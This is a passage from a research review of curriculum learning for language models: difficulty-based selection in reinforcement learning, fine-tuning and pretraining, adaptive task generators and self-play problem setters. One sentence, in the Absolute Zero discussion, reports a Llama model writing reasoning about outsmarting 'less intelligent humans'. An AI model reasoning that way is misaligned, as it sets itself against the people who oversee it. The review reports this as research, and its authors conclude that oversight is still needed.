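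Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and some results from reinforcement learning are more favourable. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model learned to solve problems at level 15 after practising only on levels 1 to 10. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations helped with problems that had 15 to 20. Both tasks repeat the same kinds of step at every level, which should make transfer unusually easy. There is much less evidence from ordinary mathematics, and the gain on AIME that Pikus and colleagues found from training on hard examples was a single problem.

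How far gains spread to harder tasks matters most when people cannot check the answers to the hardest ones. A trainer cannot reward correct solutions to those tasks, so any improvement on them has to come from practice on easier, checkable tasks. If gains reach only neighbouring levels of difficulty, a model will improve on uncheckable tasks slightly harder than the checkable ones, but perhaps not on much harder ones. Practising on tasks near the limit of what people or software can check would then be more useful than practising on easy tasks, provided the model sometimes succeeds at the harder ones.

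## Whether the idea holds for supervised fine-tuning and pretraining

A model can learn from a written solution to a problem it always fails, so the argument from zero-signal tasks doesn't apply to supervised training. If supervised training has a best level of difficulty, there must be another reason for it.

### Where the supervised signal is largest

A language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Supervised training minimises −ln q, where q is the probability of the token that comes next in the supplied solution. According to the gradient in *ProFit* (2026), an update raises the correct token's score in proportion to

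1 − q

and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. The upward push is 0.99 if the model gives the correct token 1 per cent, 0.5 at 50 per cent and 0.01 at 99 per cent. For comparison, p(1 − p), the slope in the one-parameter model of reinforcement learning, is only about 0.01 at a success rate of 1 per cent. The supervised signal grows as the model gets worse, which is also how supervised training avoids the plateaus in Huang and colleagues' theory.

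A model's success rate on a problem is a poor guide to how much training on a given solution will change the model. If the model gives 97 per cent probability to each of the 200 tokens in a solution, it has a 0.2 per cent chance of writing exactly that solution, yet the push on each token is only 0.03. The model may also often solve the problem with differently worded solutions.

The factor 1 − q comes from the logarithm, not from having a written solution. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, study a family of training goals that minimise (1 − q^α)/α. The push on the correct token is then

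q^α × (1 − q)

When α is close to zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. When α is 1, training maximises the expected share of correct tokens, and the push is q(1 − q), which has the same form as the learnability score. When α is 10, the push peaks when q is 91 per cent.

The best choice depended on how much the model already knew. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens in a set of mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average score on five tests from 20.2 to 22.7 per cent, while training with α = 1 raised it to 36.5. Ordinary fine-tuning that skipped every token with a probability below 20 per cent raised it to 38.2. On medical questions, where the average probability was about 0.5, the choice of α made no clear difference. On puzzles with letters drawn in keyboard characters, where it was about 0.01, ordinary fine-tuning was best.

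So the tokens with the largest gradients can be the least useful, at least for a model that already knows the subject. An unlikely token may be only one of several good choices. If a solution continues with "Hence" where the model would have written "So", training lowers the probability of "So", although "So" was also fine. *ProFit* describes this as a penalty on valid paraphrases. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) adds that positions where the model is uncertain dominate the updates when there are few examples, and pull the model away from what it learned in pretraining. Forgetting can therefore make very surprising solutions worse training material, even when they are correct.

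### Known, mislabelled and learnable examples

Some examples surprise a model because they are wrong, or because nobody could predict them. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, proposed a way to tell these from examples that the model has yet to learn. They train a second, often smaller model on separate data and define

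reducible loss = error of the current model − error of the second model

If the second model also assigns a low probability to an example, even though it was trained on similar ones, more training of that kind would probably not raise the probability. Three invented examples show how this works.

| Example | Current model's q | Error | Second model's q | Error | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
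| Known | 98% | 0.02 | 95% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Mislabelled | 5% | 3.00 | 5% | 3.00 | 0 |
| Learnable | 20% | 1.61 | 80% | 0.22 | 1.39 |

Selecting by reducible loss picks a learnable example over a mislabelled one, even when the mislabelled one has the larger error. Reducible loss resembles learning progress, but a trainer can compute it before the current model has made any progress, because it uses what another model has already learned.

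Mindermann and colleagues drew ten times as many examples as each batch needed and trained on the 10 per cent with the highest reducible loss. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-10 images, with the original labels and with 10 per cent of them changed at random.

| Rule | Original labels | 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 87% | 85% |
| Largest error | 90% | 28% |
| Largest reducible loss | 91% | 91% |

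Training on the examples with the largest errors worked well with the original labels but failed badly when some labels were wrong. This is good evidence that wrong labels can make supervised training work best on examples that are easier than the hardest ones.

The largest saving came on Clothing-1M, a million photographs of clothes from the web with unreliable labels. Selection needed 18 times fewer updates than random order, averaged over several kinds of network. Computation fell only 2.7-fold when the second model was included. Part of the difference comes from scoring. Scoring an example takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so scoring ten candidates for each one kept takes more than three times as much computation as the update. Mindermann and colleagues designed the method for trainers with plentiful data and spare machines to do the scoring. *No Train No Gain*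 (2023) points out that many runs can share the second model and its scores, but that a trainer without spare machines has to spend computation on the current model's scoring in every run.

Researchers soon applied the idea to language models. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) used a small model to compute the second score, and in *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) applied the measure to individual tokens. They first trained a model with about a billion parameters on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and tracked its error on a separate sample. The error stayed low for 51 per cent of the tokens, stayed high for 11 per cent, rose for 12 per cent and fell noticeably for only 26 per cent.

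They then trained on only the 60 per cent of tokens with the highest reducible loss. Average accuracy on nine tests was 38.1 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent when training on every token. A model with seven billion parameters reached 66.2 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent. The model still has to process the tokens it doesn't train on, so dropping 40 per cent of them saves less than 40 per cent of the computation.

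Much of this gain may come from the second model's training data rather than from difficulty. That model had trained on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics, some of it written by GPT models, so its scores also favoured tokens typical of good worked solutions. Without such a collection, Lin and colleagues found an average improvement of at most 3.3 per cent. The tests and data may not be fully comparable, but the difference suggests that selection worked largely by passing on information from the carefully chosen mathematics.

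The threshold that Li, Qiu and colleagues used is a simpler successor that needs no second model. But it can't tell a mislabelled token from a learnable one if the learnable one starts with a probability below 20 per cent. In that case, it drops both examples in the lower rows of the first table. That would explain why dropping unlikely tokens helped in mathematics, and why ordinary training was better on puzzles where nearly every correct token starts out unlikely.

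### Hard examples when data are plentiful

Even with perfect labels, the best difficulty can depend on how many examples there are. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) analysed a one-layer network that learns to sort inputs into two classes, and asked which examples to keep when discarding the rest. They counted an example as hard if it lay close to the true boundary between the classes. Keeping the hardest examples gave the lowest error on new inputs when there were many examples per parameter, but keeping the easiest was better when there were few. An image network trained on parts of CIFAR-10 showed the same reversal.

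A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a learner estimates the direction that separates two classes by averaging its examples, with the signs reversed for one class. Each example then contributes in proportion to its distance from the boundary. If these distances follow a bell curve, the average distance is 1.27 standard deviations for the easier half of the examples, which lie farther from the boundary, and 0.32 for the harder half. An easy example therefore gives about four times as much information about the direction. Once the learner has a rough estimate of the direction, it classifies the easy examples correctly, and only examples near the boundary can reveal its remaining errors.

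In the theory, keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples speeds up learning only for a while. For the advantage to last, the share kept must shrink as the collection grows. Trainers also need a good measure of difficulty, and most measures that had worked on small image collections did poorly on the much larger ImageNet.

Work on language models has since turned mostly to other ways of choosing text. *Beyond Random Sampling* (Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and describes methods that filter by perplexity, balance different sources, or use another model to judge quality and variety. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand solutions looks like the case where data are scarce, which would favour easy examples. But the comparison is loose, because the network in the theory starts from nothing, while fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model.

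### Solutions that suit the student

Developers often fine-tune a small model, the student, on solutions written by a larger one, the teacher. They can vary the difficulty of the solutions while keeping the problems the same. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) did this in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, using the 7,500 training problems in MATH. They compared long solutions full of checking and reconsidering with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for some of their ten students.

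| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% | 16.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% | 39.7% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% | 48.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Short solutions worked better than long ones for students with up to three billion parameters, but worse for larger students. The three Llama students with up to eight billion parameters followed the same pattern. The evidence against large teachers is weaker, because the small teacher gave better results only for students with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

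Training the three-billion-parameter student on a mixture of one long solution to every four short ones raised its score to 45.9 per cent, higher than training on either kind alone. However, three extra correct answers on AMC, a test of 40 problems, accounted for 1.5 points of the mixture's 2.6-point lead over short solutions.

Other results on strong teachers conflict. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the best of several teachers, Kimi-K3, produced the worst student, which scored 19.7 on a benchmark called CL-bench, while a middling teacher produced the best, which scored 22.8. Kimi-K3's student reasoned at roughly the same length as its teacher but did not perform as well. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) found that the effect of a large gap between teacher and student does not consistently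 outweigh other factors, and that the stronger teacher tends to be preferable when the candidate teachers differ substantially. It also found that students often ended up worse than before fine-tuning, so an experiment that compares two teachers without testing the original student could miss that both made the student worse.

Students may sometimes learn best from an intermediate teacher. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), a review, describes experiments with interpolated teachers, whose style shifts gradually until they no longer think at length. Students typically did best with a teacher at an intermediate setting. The review also reports that small students can get much worse after training on even a small amount of long material.

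A trainer can also use the student's own probabilities to choose which solution to train it on. GRAPE, from *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025), takes several responses to the same request and keeps the one to which the student gives the highest average log-probability. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) considers the same choice among mathematics solutions that all reach the right answer, and proposes scoring the reasoning locally instead of averaging over the whole solution.

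GRAPE's rule conflicts with the simple gradient argument. If a student typically gives the tokens of one solution a probability of 90 per cent and those of another 60 per cent, training on the first raises the correct tokens' scores by about 0.1, and training on the second raises them by about 0.4. GRAPE picks the first, on the theory that the student can absorb it more easily. The rule must have a limit, because the most probable solution of all would be close to what the student already writes and would teach it very little. If both considerations matter, the best solution is somewhere in between, but where depends on the student and the pool of solutions, and none of these arguments implies that it is at 50 per cent.

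### Choosing by the model's own success rate

Few fine-tuning studies use the model's success rate, which is central to the debate about reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues used it in their selection test, and the middle third of problems tended to work best for their Llama model. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Progressive Mastery*, used success rates to order problems. They gave a model 16 attempts at each of 9,255 MATH problems, divided the problems into three equal groups, and fine-tuned on the easiest group first. For the hardest problems, they moved the opening of the solution into the question as a hint.

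Average accuracy on five tests was 1.0 point higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 5.0 points higher for one with seven billion. But 4.5 of those 5.0 points came from AMC, where the larger model solved 18 of 40 problems instead of nine. Its largest drop was on the 500 problems of MATH500, where accuracy fell from 68.8 to 63.0 per cent. The experiment also combines ordering with hints, so it is weak evidence for the effect of either.

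Wu, Qian and colleagues got better results when the later stages included some easier problems, which they attribute to less forgetting. They also found that including the hardest problems without hints was harmful. However, they tested this only with GRPO, and the result doesn't show that training on a written solution to such a problem is harmful.

In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured a task's difficulty by how much text a model must write before it gets the task right. They fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter student on a 253-billion-parameter teacher's solutions to ten kinds of algorithmic task, then tested the student on those ten kinds and two new ones.

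| Training | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 46.3% |
| Random order | 41.8% ± 2.6 | 41.7% ± 1.4 |
| Easy to hard | 44.4% ± 0.8 | 48.3% ± 5.1 |

Training in random order made the student slightly worse, and the easy-to-hard schedule made it slightly better, though the margin of error on new tasks is too wide to show an improvement over no training. The schedule also changed the mix of tasks as well as their order. Its formula makes easier tasks more likely to be selected throughout training, so the student practised more of them in total. The difference may come from leaving out hard solutions that a small student can't use.

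### Ordering text during pretraining

Pretraining has no problems to solve, and most runs use each piece of text only once, so a curriculum sets the order in which the text appears. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models, mostly with half a billion parameters and on 10 billion tokens each. They ordered web text by six measures, including length, variety of words, readability and compressibility. Only one of the six, perplexity, depends on a model's predictions, so most of these experiments don't test practice at the edge of competence.

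The best schedules reached the accuracy of random order in 18 to 45 per cent fewer updates, though the 45 per cent figure comes from a run that reached 99.5 per cent of the baseline's best accuracy. With strict ordering, the advantage appeared mainly in the first 4 billion tokens and had mostly narrowed by the end. Ordering by perplexity helped early and hurt later, probably because the text with the highest perplexity was often noisy.

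When a model trained on an easy-to-hard schedule reaches its best accuracy before the end, it has not yet seen the hardest text, so its gains could come from filtering out that text as well as from the ordering. To separate the two effects, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues took three schedules that peaked early, collected the text each had used up to its peak, and trained new models on the same text in random order. These models beat ordinary random training but fell short of the ordered versions, so both filtering and ordering seem to have helped. The comparison somewhat favours ordering, because the researchers chose each stopping point to match the ordered run's peak.

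Curricula also worked as a warm-up before ordinary training, with gains of up to 3.5 per cent. A model with three billion parameters gained 2.0 per cent, and a half-billion-parameter model was still ahead by 3.1 per cent after 100 billion tokens. Repeat runs of six schedules gave similar results. However, a half-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens did no better than guessing on three of the tests. It scored 19 per cent on ARC-Challenge and 18 on OpenBookQA, where guessing gives about 25, and 49 on WinoGrande, where guessing gives 50. Small differences in the average score therefore depend on the few tests on which such a model does better than guessing.

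Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, trained models with 14 million to one billion parameters for much longer, on 300 billion tokens. They ordered the same text by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency, or by its variety of verbs. With random order, the smallest models had noisier gradients, and the output layers of models with up to 160 million parameters deteriorated late in training. The ordered runs largely avoided this. The differences had narrowed by 410 million parameters and remained small at one billion.

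The table shows accuracy on one test of grammar in questions, which Elgaar and Amiri singled out because the orders differed on it repeatedly.

| Parameters | Random order | Ordered by verb variety |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 42.4% | 54.6% |
| 70 million | 63.9% | 77.5% |
| 160 million | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| 410 million | 83.7% | 82.2% |

Ordering by word frequency hurt other skills, lowering accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points on average. Reversing the verb-based order in a 31-million-parameter model removed the accuracy advantage it had shown late in training, so the direction mattered. But the direction also determines when the model trains on each source. Computer code has few verbs, for example, so it tends to come early, and the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of training on code first.

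The two studies cover different stages of training. The three-billion-parameter model of Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues was trained on about 13 tokens per parameter, while Elgaar and Amiri's 410-million-parameter model was trained on more than 700. The gains in the first study may resemble those in Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's image experiments, where easy-first schedules helped mainly in short runs. Neither study tested models near the size that developers now release.

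Some developers change the mix of training data during pretraining. According to Elgaar and Amiri, the OLMo 2 team followed a long first stage with a shorter one that drew more heavily on high-quality sources, and the Llama 3 team also adjusted its mix during training. Both changes concerned the source and quality of the text, which developers can judge without measuring how difficult it is for the model.

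## Whether the supply of frontier tasks can be kept up

A selection rule can only pick from existing problems, so training at the edge of competence can keep working over a long run only if people or programs keep producing tasks at the right level. On GSM8K, once the model was close to 95 per cent accuracy, LILO ran short of problems that the model solved on some attempts but not others.

### Why a fixed pool runs out

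Suppose a pool contains 1,000 problems with difficulties spread evenly from −5 to 5, and a model's success rate on each follows the formula from item response theory. The model solves a problem between 5 and 95 per cent of the time if the problem's difficulty is within about 2.9 of the model's ability. At an ability of 0, 589 problems are in this range. At 5 there are 294, and at 7 only 94, so a filter would have to test roughly ten problems to find one in the range. At 8 there are none, because the model solves even the hardest problem more than 95 per cent of the time.

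Something similar seems to have happened to ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small reasoning model. Its developers trained it on about 136,000 problems for more than 20,000 hours of processor time, until its scores levelled off. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) report in *RLVE* that another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average on six benchmarks by only 0.49 points. Training on newly generated problems raised it by 3.37 points in 1,100 hours, so the model could still learn.

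### Generators with a difficulty setting

Those new problems came from 400 small programs that Zeng and colleagues call environments. Each generates problems of one kind at any difficulty level from 0 upwards and checks the answers. In the sorting environment, a higher level means a longer list. Checking can be much easier than solving. The integration environment, for instance, generates a function, differentiates it and gives the model the derivative to integrate.

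Training in each environment starts at level 0. Once the model has made enough attempts at the highest current level and succeeded in at least 90 per cent of them, the program adds the next level and drops the lowest if the range has become too wide. With a limit of four levels, a model that has just mastered level 6 would practise on levels 4 to 7. The rule does not aim for a success rate of one half. The program also never brings back a dropped level, so a model that forgets how to do the easy ones gets no more practice on them.

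The researchers first compared the moving range with fixed ranges in two environments, sorting and multiplication. With only levels 0 and 1, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero. With levels 0 to 100, some problems still gave mixed results, but far fewer than with the moving range. All the runs used DAPO's filter, so a low share of these problems made every update slower.

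They then trained four models on 256 environments together. After 400 updates, the highest level in use varied from 0 to 12 across environments. A fixed range of 0 to 20 includes all of those levels, but models trained on it consistently did worse than those trained on the moving range when tested on 2,500 problems from 50 environments left out of training. The fixed range was a weak baseline, though. In an environment where the moving range had reached only level 3, 17 of the 21 levels in the fixed range were harder than any the moving range had used. A narrower fixed range would have done better, but no single range could suit both an environment stuck at level 0 and another at level 12.

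Performance on the unseen environments also rose as the number of training environments grew from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. One environment can already generate endless problems, so a trainer needs new kinds of problems as well as harder ones. In the comparison on ProRL-1.5B-v2, the new problems differed in kind from the old ones and also adapted to the model, so the gain of 3.37 points can't be credited to adaptive difficulty alone.

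People wrote all 400 environments by hand. When the team asked leading language models to write them, the results had ambiguous instructions, unreliable generators or checkers that failed on unexpected answers. Stronger coding models may do better than those tried in 2025.

### Searching a generator's settings

Many generators have several settings and no single scale of difficulty. Faro and colleagues treat each combination of settings as a *level* and search for levels at the edge of competence while the model trains. If a model solves s of n attempts at a problem, they score the problem as

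1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

and average this over recent problems from the same level. With eight attempts, one success scores 0.875, four successes score 0.5, and eight or none score zero. On average, the score is highest for a problem with a true success rate of about 26 per cent. It has the same formula as the average update in MaxRL, so it favours tasks somewhat harder than those solved half the time. It needs no extra rollouts, because it uses the ones from training.

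The method keeps a limited store of levels and trains mostly on those with high scores, but it also revisits levels it has not used for a while. At each update, it replaces some of the chosen levels with random ones and changes a single setting in some of the others, most often in levels with success rates between 5 and 95 per cent. It adds each new level to the store and, when the store is full, removes the level with the lowest priority.

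The table compares accuracy on unseen levels with that of the best of the other methods, most of which used a fixed set of levels. Each figure is the average of four runs.

| Task and model | Updates | Best alternative | Frontier Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 44.7% | 50.9% |
| Countdown, Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 33.8% | 39.2% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing), Qwen3-4B | 200 | 41.1% | 45.2% |
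| Decimal arithmetic, Qwen3-4B-Base | 200 | 31.0% | 34.7% |
| Largest island in a grid, Olmo3-7B | 500 | 52.0% | 73.7% |
| Dice probabilities, Qwen3-4B-Base | 500 | 33.3% | 71.8% |

The advantage was 4 to 6 points in the short runs and over 20 in the long ones. On dice and islands, the other methods plateaued after about 200 updates, as we would expect if their levels had run out of useful problems.

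On the dice task, a version that only changed existing levels reached 62.5 per cent, while one that only added random levels reached 33.5 per cent. Most random levels are probably far too easy or too hard, whereas a small change to a useful level often gives another useful one. Changing levels also let the method move beyond its starting range of difficulty. Part of the gain comes from not having to know in advance which settings the model will need, since a trainer who knew could have put them in the fixed pool.

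### Regret and adversarial designers

Faro and colleagues call their score *regret*, after the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own in earlier work on simulated agents. In 2020 Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced PAIRED, in which one agent designs levels for two others. A designer rewarded simply for making the learner fail would build mazes with no exit. PAIRED instead rewards it for

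second agent's score − learner's score

If the second agent scores 0.9 in a maze and the learner scores 0.2, the designer receives a reward of 0.7, the difference between the two scores. If the maze has no exit, both agents score zero and the designer's reward is also zero. The designer is therefore rewarded for building mazes that can be solved but that the learner has not yet mastered.

*Prioritised level replay*, published the following year, uses no designing agent. *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) explains that a generator produces levels without regard to the learner, and a score determines which stored levels the learner plays again. One such score approximates regret by adding up how far results exceeded the learner's predictions. ACCEL, from 2022, also makes small edits to stored levels, much as Frontier Learning edits a generator's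 settings.

These scores often fail to find levels at the edge of competence, so Rutherford and colleagues replaced them with p(1 − p). Faro and colleagues can estimate regret more directly because their problems have right-or-wrong answers and are each attempted several times. They assume that a problem solved once could be solved every time.

### Models that set their own problems

A language model can write problems on subjects for which nobody has built a generator. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of the same model and train one to set mathematics problems for the other. Nobody supplies problems or answers. The solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If p̂ is the share of attempts that give that answer, the setter's reward is

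1 − 2 × |p̂ − 0.5| − (share of the batch taken up by similar questions)

with a minimum of zero. Before the deduction for similar questions, the setter earns 1 if five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 if seven do and nothing if all ten do. After a few updates, it writes 8,000 questions, and the solver trains on those where three to seven of its answers agreed. The two then repeat the cycle. To justify the peak at one half, Huang and colleagues cite Bae and colleagues' approximate bound.

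The figures are averages over seven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | Untrained setter | Trained setter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6% | 45.0% | 49.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6% | 52.1% | 53.7% |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6% | 27.5% | 29.3% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

All four models improved, and all did better with a trained setter than with an untrained one. Qwen3-8B-Base, though, made most of its gain even with the untrained setter.

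Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one model as both proposer and solver, and replace the vote with a computer. The model writes a Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model must then predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or reconstruct the program from examples. The proposer's reward is

1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

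which is the same formula as Faro and colleagues' regret, so this setter aims for the hardest solvable tasks while R-Zero's aims for the middle.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on programming and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. The best comparison model of the same size, trained on 57,000 human-curated problems, scored 48.6. Scores rose by 5.7 points for a three-billion-parameter model and by over 13 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but by only 3.2 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

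The reward for good tasks contributed little to this gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver but not the proposer, the average for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B model fell from 46.8 to 45.4. An outside replication on LessWrong, *reproducing absolute zero*, reports that accuracy rose by about 10 points over 200 epochs, while the proposer's reward stayed quite low until step 180. Most of the benefit in *Absolute Zero* therefore seems to come from practice with reliably checked answers, and less of it from aiming at a particular difficulty.

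### Rewarding the teacher for the student's progress

A success rate can't show whether practice on one problem helps with another. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measure that help directly. They took mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts and trained a copy of the model, the teacher, to write easier ones. The teacher's reward for a set of 64 questions and answers is

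student's accuracy on the hard problems after practising − its accuracy before

The student trains on the set for ten updates, is tested on 64 of the hard problems, and is then reset to its earlier state. If recent rewards average more than one percentage point, the improved student becomes the new starting point. The teacher never sees the hard problems.

This reward measures learning progress on the tasks that matter instead of the tasks practised, and measuring it that way takes a lot of computation. One extra correct answer out of 64 changes the reward by 1.6 points, more than the threshold for promoting a student. The researchers therefore average over several students trained in parallel, so every reward requires several short training runs.

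They then trained new students on the hard problems, with or without the teacher's questions, and tested them on other problems that the original model had failed 128 times. On the MATH problems, pass@32 was 9.6 per cent without the questions and 18.9 per cent with them. Training without the questions but with four times as many rollouts per problem added only 2.8 points. On HARP, another collection of competition problems, the questions added 4.2 points. Questions from both runs also helped on a third collection, OlympiadBench.

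On MATH, real problems still worked better than the teacher's questions, which gave about three-quarters of the gain from adding 6,750 ordinary MATH problems. A random 128 real problems did about as well as the full 6,750. Self-made questions are therefore most useful when no easier problems are available. The teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, which suggests that writing useful practice questions and solving hard problems are partly separate skills.

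### Wrong answers that look like difficult questions

R-Zero rewards the setter according to how often the solver's answers agree, which can differ a lot from how often they are right. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question three times in ten and the same wrong answer five times. Agreement is 50 per cent, so the setter earns the full reward, and the solver then trains towards the wrong answer. A question with two plausible readings can also split the solver's answers evenly, and may continue to do so however much the solver practises.

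The questions became harder over successive rounds, and the official answers became less reliable. Huang and colleagues used Gemini to judge the answers to 500 questions at each stage.

| Solver updates | 0.6B model: accuracy | 0.6B: answers correct | 4B model: accuracy | 4B: answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 27.4% | 71% | 48.1% | 71% |
| 30 | 27.2% | 53% | 48.4% | 56% |
| 45 | 25.1% | 51% | 49.1% | 49% |
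| 60 | 25.2% | 44% | 46.5% | 42% |

Both models eventually got worse. The researchers doubt that wrong answers are the main cause, because the smaller model began to decline when 71 per cent of its answers were right, while the larger one was still improving at 49 per cent. But the smaller model's first decline was only a quarter of a point. It first fell substantially when about half the answers were right, and the larger model did so at 42 per cent, so wrong answers may explain more of the collapse than the researchers suggest.

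The questions in Sundaram and colleagues' experiment were useful even though only 33 per cent had fully correct answers. The source of the wrong answers may explain this. If a teacher supplies a wrong answer that the student never gives, every attempt fails and the student learns nothing from the question. In R-Zero, a wrong official answer is always one the solver often gives, so training reinforces it.

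*Absolute Zero* avoids the vote by running code to check answers. Zhao and colleagues also run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ. This removes many tasks with random answers but not all, since two runs of a program that returns a random bit would agree half the time. Checking by running code works only for tasks that a computer can settle. Even with reliable checking, the Llama model occasionally wrote disturbing reasoning, in one case about outsmarting "less intelligent humans", and the researchers conclude that such systems still need oversight.

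Others have changed the setter's guidance or its reward. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the setter zero to five existing examples each time, to keep its questions close to real ones. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) rewards disagreement among several solvers instead of one solver's uncertainty. This resembles query by committee, but like the original reward, it can favor ambiguous questions, since these can divide several solvers too. For models that learn to use tools on images, *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that uncertainty doesn't show whether a question needs a tool, or whether solving it would teach the model to use one.

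### Narrowing variety

A teacher model that finds one type of question with a high reward can keep producing it. Sundaram and colleagues trained some teachers with a reward for moderate difficulty and others with a reward for student progress. They compared the variety of the questions using the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different questions a set contains. In sets of 128 questions, the teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty scored 10.8, compared with 32.0 and 34.7 for those rewarded for student progress and 34.9 for the untrained model.

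Students made little or no progress on any of the three collections when trained on questions from one of the three teachers rewarded for moderate difficulty. These three teachers' questions had correct answers more often, 55 per cent of the time, so the lack of variety is a more likely cause than errors. With only three such teachers, the failure rate is very uncertain.

Two other experiments suggest that variety can matter more than precise difficulty. Removing the deduction for similar questions lowered R-Zero's mathematics average by 3.3 points, while removing the filter on agreement lowered it by 1.7, though the filter mattered more on general reasoning tests. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer normally sees earlier tasks and must write something different. Removing those examples lowered performance by 3.0 points, about twice as much as leaving the proposer untrained.

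### Instability and forgetting

A good supply of tasks doesn't help a learner that has stopped improving. Obando-Ceron and colleagues studied this problem by training agents with PPO for two billion steps in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics-based control tasks. On the most complex tasks, prioritised level replay kept prioritising levels that the agent rarely solved, where p(1 − p) is low. Meanwhile, the agent's parameters grew larger in magnitude, its internal representations became less varied, and its predictions ranked situations less accurately by how well they would turn out.

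One remedy improved learning without changing the curriculum's rule. It limits the size of each parameter and has the agent predict rewards as a distribution over ranges instead of a single number. It helped with prioritised level replay, ACCEL and sampling for learnability. It also helped when levels came from a fixed random distribution, so adaptive curricula are not the only source of the problem. On the simplest tasks, agents without the remedy got worse between two and five billion training steps, while agents with it kept improving.

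The remedy also reduced forgetting when training moved from simple tasks to medium ones and back. Ordinary agents lost much of what they had gained on medium test tasks, while the stabilised agents kept more of it. These results may not carry over fully to language models. GRPO has no second network to predict rewards, so only the limit on parameter size would apply directly, and the experiments don't test whether that limit would help language models.
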